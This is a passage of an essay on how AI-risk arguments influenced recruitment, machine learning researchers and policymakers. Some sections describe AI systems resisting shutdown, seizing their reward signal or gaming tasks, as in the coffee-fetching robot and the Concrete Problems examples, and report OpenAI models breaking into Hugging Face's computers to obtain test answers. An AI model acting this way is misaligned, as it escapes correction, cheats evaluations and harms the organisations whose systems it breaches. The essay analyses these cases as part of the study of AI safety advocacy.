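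According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI itself responded that the world may at some point need to pace AI and that it hoped to help build the means to do so. In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He weighed this against what people now alive stand to gain, and recalled that his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Both sides of his comparison concern the present generation, as they do in Bostrom's models.

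Those models also show that time is valuable only if people use it to reduce the risk quickly enough. An argument from pace leaves open how much time that takes, which nobody can say without some view of how hard the problem is. In his second essay on pacing, published on 30 November, Amodei rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable and said he believed developers can build AI safely. The next day Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomed the essay but argued that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement.

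## Effects on recruitment

Reducing the risk from AI takes people who will work on it for years, as well as people who sign open letters. In the 2010s, many of these long-term workers came through effective altruism. If the likelihood argument recruits better than the stakes argument, it should have brought in more of them, or people who were unmoved by talk of future generations. Recruiters have written a good deal about which argument works, mostly from personal impressions.

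### What 80,000 Hours told people choosing a career

80,000 Hours' *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* (2016) announced a profile of AI risk a few weeks after the program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players. It said that many experts saw a "significant chance" of superintelligence this century, and that the field had well under $10 million a year in funding.

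Wiblin (2017), in *Positively shaping the development of artificial intelligence*, put the risk of a "serious catastrophe" from machine intelligence at 1–10% over the next hundred years. He estimated that fewer than 100 people were working on making AI safe. He compared people facing smarter machines to gorillas, whose fate now depends on humans, and noted that homeowners buy fire insurance without being certain they will have a fire. He made no appeal to future generations. He warned would-be advocates that sensational claims could make the subject less credible.

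80,000 Hours, effective altruism's careers service, was introducing AI mainly through the likelihood argument five years before Nanda and Alexander recommended doing so. It made the stakes argument on another page, *The case for reducing existential risks*, which starts with people who will be alive this century. The page calculates that a 3% chance of extinction in a world of ten billion people means 300 million expected deaths, probably more than malaria and the other diseases of poverty will cause. It then calls this figure a "huge underestimate" because it leaves out future generations. Introducing its interview with Garfinkel, 80,000 Hours (2020) said that arguments about AI and the long-term future had motivated "lots of career changes".

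By August 2022 the estimate of the risk had risen. Hilton (2022), in *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, estimated about a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a hundred years, but accepted that the true figure could be 0.5% or well over 50%. He began with surveys of AI researchers and the speed of recent progress, and took his main argument from Carlsmith's report. ChatGPT cannot explain the higher figure, because it was released three months later. Hilton still appealed to the long term as well, calling AI the biggest known threat to "humanity's long-term flourishing".

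The larger change came in March 2025, when 80,000 Hours said in *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that it would put its main effort into helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. It would do less to build the effective altruism community and almost no new research on careers unrelated to AI. Staff thought AGI by 2030 was plausible, much sooner than most of them would have predicted five years earlier. They said their values had not changed and admitted that they were "taking a bet". They attributed the shift to the technology and did not claim that the old pitch had stopped working.

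The newer introductions also draw on recent AI progress. Qureshi (2025), in *New 80,000 Hours problem profile on the risks of power-seeking AI*, explains that the 2022 profile made a mostly theoretical case and that its replacement uses recent experiments on how AI systems behave. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, published in February 2026, stresses how quickly AI could transform society and argues that people should prepare even if the chance of a very fast transformation is only about 10%.

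80,000 Hours still appeals to concern for future generations. Its current career guide, *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, asks whether a child stepping on your broken glass matters less if it happens a hundred years from now. The guide discusses global poverty, then factory farming, then the million generations that might follow ours, and only then AI. Because 80,000 Hours has used arguments from both astronomical stakes and near-term likelihood throughout, its history cannot provide a before-and-after test of how either affects recruitment.

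### The case for recruiting on existential risk alone

Claire Zabel led the Open Philanthropy team that funded the growth of the longtermist part of effective altruism. *EA and Longtermism* (Zabel, 2023), an edited version of a memo she wrote in July 2022 for a retreat, argued that recruiters who care most about existential risk should talk more about it and less about effective altruism or longtermism.

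She asked these recruiters to imagine waking up without their memories and learning that an existential catastrophe might be close. She thought they would start by telling people about the danger, rather than first teaching them a philosophy of doing good and persuading them to care about the distant future. Her pitch was that "you and your loved ones might literally die" because a small group of people is being reckless with technology.

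Nanda wanted to remove premises that give newcomers a reason to say no. Zabel was more interested in people who seem to agree with effective altruism but find it a bit too utilitarian or philosophical, and so do something that excites them more. She noted that people with no interest in effective altruism do much of the valuable work in global health and farm animal welfare, and expected that such people could do a lot for AI safety too.

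She thought her approach would have been worth trying in 2012, though the case for it would have been far weaker. Since then, Covid-19 had made man-made pandemics easier to imagine and had shown respected institutions coping badly. More credible people had explained the danger from AI, and AI itself had improved, which by 2023 she thought was the most important change. If she is right, it makes little sense to ask how much recruitment came from the argument and how much from the technology, because a warning that AI may soon kill you is much more persuasive to someone who has used a capable AI system.

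Zabel also gave the best evidence against her proposal. She knew of relatively few people whom the existential-risk pitch alone had drawn into full-time work on AI or biological risks, and a large share of those doing valuable work had come from effective altruism. Recruiters had put most of their effort into effective altruism, which explains part of the difference, but the size of the difference still surprised her. When she published the memo, she added that people drawn in by the existential-risk pitch alone seemed less scarce in 2023 than they had in 2022. She recommended moving a moderate amount of effort to that pitch for a few years while continuing to recruit through effective altruism.

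Several people who replied to Zabel feared that support would be shallower. One expected people to agree that extinction is bad, perhaps like a post about it, and then do nothing, whereas effective altruism had a philosophy deep enough to keep people involved for decades. He also wanted someone to test the idea and said he would love to be wrong. Another suggested that if effective altruists in the early 2010s had stopped teaching their principles and only promoted the best charities, the movement might have taken much longer to notice AI.

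Lifland and Zabel raised different concerns about honesty. Lifland worried about advocates who care about future people but leave them out of the pitch. Zabel felt it was "a bit dicey" to introduce newcomers to effective altruism in general while expecting them to end up in one particular place. A recruiter could avoid both problems by saying at the start what the work is and why they do it, though the conversation would take longer.

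### FTX and the longtermist label

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, between the memo and its publication. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been effective altruism's most famous donor, and the FTX Future Fund had promised large sums to longtermist projects. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. After the collapse, anyone who introduced themselves to students as a longtermist risked having to discuss him.

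*The toxic ideology of longtermism*, by the philosopher Alice Crary (2023), treated longtermism as an outgrowth of a "utilitarianism-inspired philanthropic programme", and its title fairly reflects how critics saw the idea in April 2023. Philosophers had been attacking longtermism since before the bankruptcy, so the scandal was not the only cause of its bad reputation.

Over the following year several organisations dropped the longtermist label. Open Philanthropy renamed Zabel's team from "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)" to "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". In *Tom Barnes's Quick takes*, Barnes (2023) noted that the Longtermism Fund had become the Emerging Challenges Fund, and that Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate to effective charities, had named a new fund "Risk and Resilience". He guessed that public relations explained almost all of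 these changes. He found it disorienting that a community which had promoted longtermism so hard in 2022 was now close to disowning the word, and that hardly anyone was saying so.

People who had made the changes disagreed. Zabel replied to Barnes's post that she had shared a draft of her argument in the summer of 2022, so it could not have been mostly about public relations. A researcher at Giving What We Can said the organisation wanted a name that also suited donors who worry about people alive today, and that Zabel's post had helped persuade it. A technical AI safety researcher objected that the phrase "PR concerns" implied everyone doing the work was a longtermist. She was not one and expected the field to contain or attract more people like her.

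Zabel wrote her memo before FTX collapsed, so the collapse did not give her the idea, but why the idea became popular in 2023 is less clear. OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, so the timing doesn't show whether people who changed their language the following year were responding to the scandal, the technical breakthrough or both.

### The Rethink Priorities experiments

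David Moss of the research organisation Rethink Priorities replied to Barnes that he knew of no study that directly tested whether the public responded better to the alternatives. His team was raising money for one. Manifund's *Testing responses to “effective altruism”, “longtermism”, “existential risk” etc* records that donors on the funding site paid for part of the study and that Open Philanthropy, which had already renamed its own team, paid for the rest.

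Rethink Priorities published three pilot studies in 2024. In the first, about 1,400 American adults read short descriptions of eight causes and said how much they liked or disliked a movement that promotes giving resources to each. For each cause, they saw either a mild description or a more controversial one, chosen at random. The mild description for AI was "Ensuring that advanced artificial intelligence is safe, through research and regulation". The more controversial one was about preventing possible threats from advanced AI "which could threaten the extinction of humanity".

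People generally liked the controversial wordings less, by a large margin for factory farming and the welfare of digital minds. There was no apparent difference for climate change or pandemics, although the stronger pandemic wording mentioned "the destruction of humanity". The researchers place AI in neither group in their discussion, so the extinction wording probably did not put people off AI safety nearly as much as talk of ending factory farming put them off animal welfare. Even an exact figure for AI would be hard to interpret, because the mild version also promised research and regulation, and people may have liked that promise more than they minded the word "extinction". The pandemic result suggests that people accept talk of human destruction when they find the threat believable. Rethink Priorities similarly suggested that the memory of Covid-19 had made such warnings sound less alarmist.

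The second study tested labels on about 2,100 American adults. A third of them saw only terms such as "effective altruism" and "existential risk reduction", a third saw only descriptions of what the terms mean, and the rest saw both. Longtermism did worst in all three groups. People picked it as their favourite less often than any other item, and as their least favourite more often. "Global catastrophic risk reduction" did fairly well in all three groups. Most terms did better when people could read a description, because many people were neutral about a name alone. Longtermism improved much less than the others, so unfamiliarity with the word cannot fully explain its poor results.

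In the third study about 1,200 British adults rated names and descriptions together on a seven-point scale.

| Item | Average rating |
|---|---|
| AI safety | 6.00 |
| Global catastrophic risk reduction | 5.95 |
| Effective giving | 5.65 |
| Longtermism | 4.75 |

The researchers estimated that about 78% of people would rate AI safety above longtermism. AI safety and global catastrophic risk reduction were also the items people most wanted to hear more about, and longtermism came last. The average person in Britain still mildly liked longtermism, rating it above the scale's midpoint of 4.

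These results surprised people who follow the subject. Before publication, Rethink Priorities let people bet on the findings in six prediction markets, and four of the markets were wrong. Bettors expected the British public to prefer effective altruism to global catastrophic risk reduction, and effective giving to AI safety. Recruiters should probably rely a little less on their own sense of what sounds appealing.

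The experiments compare labels more than arguments. The term "AI safety" doesn't imply that a catastrophe is likely or unlikely, and someone motivated only by the number of future lives could work on it. The wording may also have made longtermism less appealing. Its description mentioned effects "potentially hundreds or thousands of years away", while the one for catastrophic risks listed pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids. Rethink Priorities warned against concluding that every longtermist message would do worse than every message about catastrophe, and said samples of this size could reliably detect only fairly large differences.

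Liking an idea also does not mean being willing to change careers for it. Recruitment depends on the few people who respond very strongly, and an average rating gives almost no information about them. Even if a field of about a thousand people had recruited all of them in Britain, a sample of 1,200 British adults would most likely include none of them. Younger respondents, who are closer to the people recruiters want, liked longtermism somewhat better than older ones did, but still rated it poorly.

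### Who actually joined

Published estimates of how many people work on AI safety go back to the first 80,000 Hours profiles. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives a more recent count, in full-time equivalents.

| Year | People working on AI safety | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Fewer than 100 | Wiblin |
| 2022 | About 300 | Hilton |
| 2022 | About 400 (300 technical, 100 non-technical) | *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* |
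| 2025 | About 1,100 (600 technical, 500 non-technical) | *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* |
| 2026 | A few thousand | 80,000 Hours |

On these figures the field grew by at least 25–30% a year between 2017 and 2022 and by about 40% a year between 2022 and 2025. Uncertainty in the 2022 count could easily account for the difference, since Hilton thought the true number could be anywhere from 100 to 1,500. The jump in 2026 comes mostly from a change in definition. 80,000 Hours considered the count of 1,100 too low because it covers only organisations that call their work AI safety.

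The number of technical researchers doubled in three years, while the number of people in non-technical work, such as policy and advocacy, grew fivefold. By 2025 nearly half the field was non-technical, up from a quarter. Non-technical work may have grown faster because the likelihood argument appeals to people outside computer science, or because governments had started to take an interest and organisations wanted staff who could talk to them.

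Spending on AI safety had been growing for years before anyone proposed a new pitch. According to Wiblin, it was $3 million in 2015 and would reach $9 million in 2017, and Hilton put it at around $50 million in 2020. Funders were also creating jobs, and Open Philanthropy's *AMA* advertised more than 20 new positions on catastrophic risks in autumn 2023. AI companies hire safety researchers too, usually at salaries no charity could match, and a good engineer may take such a job without feeling strongly about either argument.

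A shortage of training places can hide how many people an argument persuades. In 2017 Wiblin described a surplus of funding and a shortage of researchers. In 2022 Hilton named a lack of senior people to supervise newcomers as one of the field's constraints. If an argument persuades a thousand students but the field can train only fifty, the headcount will rise by fifty. Applications to courses and fellowships would measure persuasion better than headcounts, although they also rise when AI is in the news or when the programmes pay more.

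In a comment on Hilton's profile, Jamie Harris gave a first-hand account of how possible recruits reacted to the older argument. British 16- to 18-year-olds who had watched a TED talk by MacAskill as part of an application very often doubted that the future was going well enough to be worth saving. Some of them, and others Harris had talked to, did not expect to feel motivated to work on AI risk, because it seemed abstract. The likelihood argument might do better with such people, since they could be pessimistic about the distant future and still want to avoid dying young. But Harris did not report trying that argument on the same audience.

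Bengio and Hinton, the best-known people to join the cause in 2023, both said the new language models led them to it. To learn whether the same is true of less famous recruits, researchers would have to ask them what they had heard, when they heard it, and whether they would have joined anyway. People are not good at judging whether they would have joined anyway, so an experiment with real advertisements would be more reliable. Rethink Priorities planned one in which each person sees a single message and can then sign up for a mailing list. In a later update on Manifund, Moss said the next studies would probably compare messages about AI with messages about effective altruism in general.

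### Whether the new recruits want the same things

MacAskill had predicted that people who joined out of fear for their own lives would drift away if AI progress slowed. Barnes had almost the opposite worry, that some people would stay when they should leave. Suppose that work on catastrophic risks is the best use of a donation only if future generations count, and that someone then shows they should not count. People who came through effective altruism ought to switch to global health or animal welfare, because they were always looking for the most effective way to help. Barnes expected people who came straight to AI risk to stay, because they don't have that habit. A commenter on Zabel's post similarly argued that someone trained to look for the best cause will take AI seriously for as long as it deserves it, but someone who starts with AI won't necessarily learn to look for the best cause.

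Both predictions could be right about different people, but MacAskill's remains untested because AI has not slowed down. The available evidence concerns a milder form of the problem. Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours saw "some concerning signs" of people pursuing AI safety and forgetting the good it was meant to serve. Koehler was also inspired by meeting people in AI safety who questioned whether the field's accepted plans were really best for the world.

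MacAskill also feared that a campaign about near-term danger would ignore futures in which everyone survives but is ruled badly. 80,000 Hours has avoided this mistake in its own material, which now warns readers about small groups using AI to seize power and about new digital beings whose welfare may matter, as well as about the risk of extinction. *Talking about longtermism isn't very important* recommends this approach more generally, on the grounds that describing a particular danger persuades people better than debating the abstract theory behind it.

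Motives may make little difference to much of the daily work. The researcher who told Barnes she was not a longtermist works on technical AI safety alongside people who are. They would be more likely to disagree when, as in a case Zabel raised, protecting the well-being of digital minds conflicts with reducing the risk of misaligned AI. An effective altruist might struggle with that choice, which would be easy for someone who joined to keep their family alive.

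## Effects on credibility with machine learning researchers

Advocates also wanted to convince machine learning researchers who had no plans to leave the field. In the mid-2010s, the appeals that won these researchers' support presented technical problems in the field's own terms, with no claims about how many lives were at stake or how likely a catastrophe was.

### The 2015 letter and its research agenda

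By 11 January 2015, more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. The letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), recommends research to make sure that AI systems "do what we want them to do". It mentions avoiding "potential pitfalls" but does not use the word "risk".

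Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, who later shared computing's highest award for their work on neural networks, all signed the 2015 open letter. So did the founders of DeepMind and the president of AAAI, the main scientific society for AI, along with Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Hawking. More than 11,000 people eventually signed. Russell, Dietterich and colleagues (2015) published the letter in *AI Magazine*, AAAI's own journal. Yudkowsky had put the danger above 50% the year before, and LeCun would later put it below 0.01%. Both could sign because the letter did not commit them to any probability. LeCun did not sign the Center for AI Safety's statement eight years later, which used the word "extinction".

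The attached research agenda, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) wrote under the same title, was more explicit. They started with unemployment, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and privacy, then divided the technical work into four topics:

- Verification means proving that a system meets its formal specification.
- Validity means making sure that a system which meets its specification does nothing unwanted.
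- Security means stopping unauthorised people from manipulating the system.
- Control means keeping the ability to correct the system once it is running.

Their example of a validity failure is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. It can repeatedly empty its dirt onto the floor and clean it up again, so the programmer should have asked for a clean floor instead.

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark then discussed the same four topics for AI that surpasses people at most cognitive tasks. Such a system might seize control of its own reward signal, much as the vacuum cleaner games its instructions. It might also resist shutdown, because it can't finish its task once it is off. Bostrom had warned of the same behaviour in *Superintelligence*, but their paper presented it to computer scientists as a harder version of a familiar bug.

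Russell, Dewey and Tegmark made one argument from probability. They wrote that the chance of building such AI "need not be high, merely non-negligible", just as a homeowner buys insurance without expecting a fire. They also noted that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This looks a little like the argument from tiny probabilities that MIRI's leaders had disowned, though the three asked only for "a modest investment" and did not multiply anything by the number of future lives. Some people still called the agenda "anti-AI".

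### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

Soon after the letter came out, the Future of Life Institute used Galef's *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015) to announce Musk's gift for AI research. One of the institute's grants supported Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), the best-known attempt to present AI safety as ordinary machine learning research. *Concrete Problems* defines accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design, and illustrates five kinds of problem with an office-cleaning robot.

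| Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|
| Side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the fastest route |
| Reward hacking | Disable its own vision so that it finds no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away somebody's phone because it can't ask about every object |
| Safe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| Distributional shift | Clean an office with the harsh materials that worked in a factory |

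These problems are harder than they look. To prevent side effects, a programmer might penalise the robot for any difference between the room's current and original states. The robot would then try to stop everyone else from changing the room too. A better penalty compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. But "doing nothing" is difficult to define for a robot that is carrying a heavy box, since letting go would drop it. Amodei and colleagues proposed experiments for each problem, so a graduate student could start work without first forming a view about superintelligence.

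"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" deliberately left out the larger danger. It noted that most public discussion of accidents had dwelt on extreme scenarios like those in Bostrom's book, and warned that invoking them could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". It described AI as likely to be overwhelmingly beneficial, and said only that the risk of larger accidents was "more difficult to gauge". Amodei and his colleagues knew the arguments about extreme scenarios well, and thanked Ord and Karnofsky for their comments.

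This approach made safety respectable partly because it required researchers to accept fewer claims about AI risk. Someone who works on side effects may believe that AI could kill everyone, or may only want to build a better cleaning robot. Support for this research is therefore weak evidence of how many researchers accept either argument for AI risk.

### Whether safety deserves more priority

In its surveys of researchers, AI Impacts asked whether society should prioritize AI safety research more than it does now. In the first wave, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 35% answered "more" and 12% "much more". A separate survey, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), included a similar question for a similar group.

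| Survey | Share who wanted more priority for AI safety research |
|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 47% |
| *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, published 2021 | 68% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 69% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 70% |

Nearly all of the increase came before ChatGPT and before Nanda and Alexander proposed a new pitch. A change of definition may explain part of it. The 2021 survey described safety as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following their operators' intentions, which few engineers would oppose. In 2023, however, Grace and colleagues compared two definitions, one mentioning long-term existential risks, and found no significant difference in the answers. If the increase is real, it happened while researchers were hearing about concrete problems, but AI was also progressing rapidly in those years.

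The flat result from 2022 to 2023 is more surprising because, in between, Hinton and Bengio had gone public with their concerns and hundreds of prominent people had signed a statement about extinction. Researchers were comparing safety with its current level, which was rising, so the amount of safety research they wanted could have grown somewhat even though the result stayed at 70%. Even so, there is no sign that the public campaign of 2023 changed many minds in the field. In the same survey, 55% said that people's concerns about future AI were due to misunderstanding AI research "to a large extent" or "almost entirely".

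### Which arguments researchers liked reading

In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Burns (2022) compared different ways of introducing AI risk. They asked roughly 28 people, chosen at random from authors at the 2021 NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR conferences, to read or watch the same eight pieces. Participants rated each piece from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

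| Overall place | Piece | Order in which participants met it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jacob Steinhardt, "More Is Different for AI" | 3 |
| 2 | Vael Gates, a talk on researchers' perceptions of AI | 7 |
| 3 | Sam Bowman, on why language researchers should engage with safety | 2 |
| 4 | John Schulman, "Frequent arguments about alignment" | 8 |
| 5 | Stuart Russell, "Of Myths and Moonshine" | 1 |
| 6 | Paul Christiano, a talk on current alignment work | 6 |
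| 7 | Ajeya Cotra, on why alignment could be hard | 5 |
| 8 | Joseph Carlsmith, a talk on existential risk from power-seeking AI | 4 |

Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, ranked first. Cotra and Carlsmith, who argued most directly that AI could cause a catastrophe, ranked last. Participants often complained that the pieces were philosophical or speculative, or dwelt on existential risk and fear. They wanted empirical evidence and the views of AI researchers. Gates and Burns noted that effective altruists tend to like the three lowest-ranked pieces.

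The explicit likelihood argument did badly with the audience best placed to judge its technical claims, but the pilot has serious limits. Steinhardt averaged 5.7 for liking and Gates 5.4, and one commenter calculated that this gap could easily be due to chance with so few participants. Everyone saw the pieces in the same order, so Carlsmith's talk came straight after Steinhardt's essays and may have suffered by comparison. Participants also saw who had written each piece and may have trusted people they knew from their own field.

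Gates and Burns did not ask whether a piece had changed anyone's mind. Steinhardt's essays say little about existential risk, so a reader could enjoy them and remain just as unconcerned. The popularity of Gates's talk is harder to discount, because it came second even though it dealt with alignment and existential risk throughout and Gates was not an AI researcher. Gates reported what other machine learning researchers thought of the arguments, including their objections, which may be why this audience liked the talk.

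Some safety specialists have reached similar conclusions about their own side. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, an interviewer asked 17 specialists in 2023 and early 2024 what mistakes their community had made. Common answers included relying too much on theoretical arguments and putting people off with weird or extreme views. Nobody from MIRI took part, though several interviewees criticised it.

### Conversations and short readings

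The second talk drew on 97 interviews that Gates conducted in February and March 2022, mostly with people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML. Gates presented two arguments to them: that highly intelligent systems will not pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that such systems will have an incentive to prevent people from shutting them down. The interviewees were split on both. Many of those who disagreed expected normal testing and engineering to catch the problems.

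At some point in the conversation, 75% of the people Gates interviewed said that people would eventually build something like AGI. Of those, 32%, or about a quarter of all interviewees, thought it could happen within 50 years. The others might have accepted the whole argument about misalignment and still felt no danger to themselves.

Five to six months later, 51% of those who replied said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT, so it can't explain these answers. But Gates had no comparison group. People may also tell a friendly interviewer that a conversation mattered even if it didn't, and a "lasting effect" could be small.

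Among 55 people who discussed whether they might work on alignment, 13 were potentially interested. Nearly all of them said they would need to learn more or have incentives or a specific research question. Some of those who weren't interested wanted examples of the problem in existing systems. *Concrete Problems* had tried to provide both research questions and examples in 2016, but only 41% of the interviewees had heard of AI alignment.

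Field tested whether a few minutes of reading could raise concern, as Gates's interviews seemed to have done. He randomly assigned each participant one of four short texts: Russell's essay, a warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *WIRED* article that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Participants became slightly more concerned afterwards, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. The texts about danger did not clearly raise concern more than the *WIRED* article did. Only 87 people completed this stage, about 22 per text, so Field could easily have missed a modest effect.

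Of Field's participants, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% thought that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. Yet 43% thought people generally overstate catastrophic risks, and 42% thought AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. Many researchers evidently accept that somebody should look into the danger but don't expect it to happen soon. Their main doubt is about timing, which a better-written argument about misalignment would not resolve.

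### Why Hinton and Bengio changed their positions

Hinton and Bengio signed the 2015 letter and continued their research much as before. Both have said they changed their minds in 2023 because the new language models made them expect human-level AI much sooner.

Hinton also gave a technical reason. He had long assumed that computers would have to become more like brains to match them, but GPT-4 made him suspect that digital systems might already learn in a better way. Many copies of one model can study different things and share what they learn almost at once, as if ten thousand people each knew whatever any one of them had learned. His argument was about how soon machines might overtake people. He left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the danger.

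Bengio already knew the argument about misalignment from Russell's book. In his essay on the psychology of AI researchers, he described how hard it was to accept that his life's work might be dangerous. This suggests that good arguments had so little effect earlier partly because researchers had no need to face the question while AGI seemed distant. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Bengio's 2023 remark about a "twenty percent probability that it turns out catastrophic".

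Neither man explained his change of view by citing the number of future lives. Both came to the likelihood argument because new evidence made one of its premises seem more likely to them. Both were also leading AI researchers, and Gates and Burns's participants had asked to hear about the danger from such people.

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report asking 4,260 AI researchers in June and July 2024 what one thing about AI most worried them. Only 3.4% of answers concerned existential risk, compared with 10.6% for malicious use and 8.8% for misinformation. One respondent was "not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself" but about how people use much less intelligent AI.

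O'Donovan and colleagues counted several related worries separately, including alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), general safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Together with existential risk, these make up at most 12%. They presented their result as a corrective to AI safety's focus on long-term, speculative risks. They also criticised the 2023 AI Impacts survey for asking researchers to put probabilities on catastrophe, which they thought showed little of the field's diversity of opinion. But the results of the two surveys are compatible, because a researcher can put a 5% probability on extinction and still worry more about fraud and propaganda, which are already happening.

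Researchers' main worries also varied with their beliefs about AGI. About 5% of researchers who considered AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. Those who doubted AGI were five times as likely to name hype.

### The sceptics

Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, said in 2015 that he didn't worry about evil AI for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. Russell answered that a better comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe there. Ng's comparison depends on there being plenty of time to respond once the problem appears. Russell's depends on companies trying to build human-level AI, which was debatable in 2015 but no longer is.

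After a conversation with Hinton in June 2023, Ng agreed that AI scientists should look for a consensus on risk, as climate scientists had, but he still could not see how AI would cause human extinction. Later that year he accused large companies of spreading the fear to burden open-source competitors with regulation. Companies may well benefit from such rules, but this doesn't explain the warnings from Hinton, who had left Google, or Bengio, who worked at a university. At the start of 2026, Ng was still complaining about hype, and he proposed reserving the term AGI for systems that can do a skilled professional's computer work over several days.

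LeCun has two main objections. The first is that language models learn too little about the physical world to reach human-level intelligence, so researchers will need a different design. He left Meta at the end of 2025 and started a company to build one. AI has since scored 94% on FrontierMath, which weakens any general claim that language models cannot reason. It doesn't refute LeCun, whose doubts were mostly about understanding and acting in the physical world. But an AI would not need to know how to load a dishwasher to speed up AI research, and the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, including Meta's chief scientist, were worried about that danger.

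LeCun's second objection is that the desire to dominate comes from human evolution, and engineers have no reason to build it into machines. In a public exchange with him in 2019, Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. Even without any desire for power, the robot will prevent people from switching it off if it can, because it can't fetch coffee when it is off. LeCun replied that designers would add other objectives as safeguards and correct them when they failed. The breach at Hugging Face in July 2026 partly supports both views. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's computers to get the answers to a test, which required no urge to dominate, and the safeguards did not stop them. But Hugging Face contained the intrusion, and developers could learn from it, as LeCun would expect.

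Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that people understand intelligence well enough to make these forecasts. In 2019 she argued that a machine clever enough to outwit humanity would be unlikely to pursue a goal so literally that it destroyed its makers. Bostrom answers that a system could understand what its designers meant, and know they would object, without caring. In June 2023 Mitchell and LeCun debated Bengio and Tegmark in public. The audience moved slightly towards the sceptics, although most still thought AI posed an existential threat.

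Mitchell also argues that high test scores can mislead, since a system may succeed through shortcuts that fail elsewhere. In a lecture at NeurIPS in December 2025, she urged researchers to borrow methods from psychologists who study babies and animals, such as designing controls to rule out simpler explanations. Her standard also applies to evidence of danger. A model that resists shutdown in a test might be pursuing a goal or imitating the many stories about robots in its training data. An experiment that could distinguish between these explanations would also meet the demand for empirical evidence from Gates and Burns's participants.

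## Effects on policymakers

Politicians discussed extinction more readily than most machine learning researchers did. Between May and October 2023, the British prime minister, the president of the European Commission and the chair of a US Senate subcommittee all raised it in public. None counted future generations among the possible victims or gave a probability.

### What governments wrote and said in 2023

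On 24 May 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". All three executives signed the Center for AI Safety's statement, which came out six days later, so the British government had probably heard the argument from the companies first.

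American senators were slower to take extinction literally. At the hearing on 16 May 2023, the first transcribed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Senator Richard Blumenthal read out an old remark by Altman that superhuman machine intelligence is probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs", which was Blumenthal's own biggest nightmare, and Altman answered a question about jobs. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of current AI, told the senators that he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear. When pressed to name that fear, Altman did not mention extinction but said that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world".

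Ten weeks later, in the July transcript of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024) hearings, Blumenthal opened with the dangers of AI, "potentially even human extinction", and said that written testimony from the witnesses, Amodei, Bengio and Russell, had reinforced the public's nightmares. But he also called job losses potentially one of the worst nightmares, and his first question was about the 2024 election. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, most feared a world in which two or three corporations control AI.

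In her annual address on 13 September, Ursula von der Leyen (2023), the president of the European Commission, quoted the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement in full. She then proposed adopting the EU's AI Act quickly, setting up an expert panel like the one on climate change, and opening Europe's supercomputers to AI start-ups. The Commission had drafted the AI Act in 2021, long before the statement, and giving start-ups more computing power would, if anything, increase the risk by speeding up AI development.

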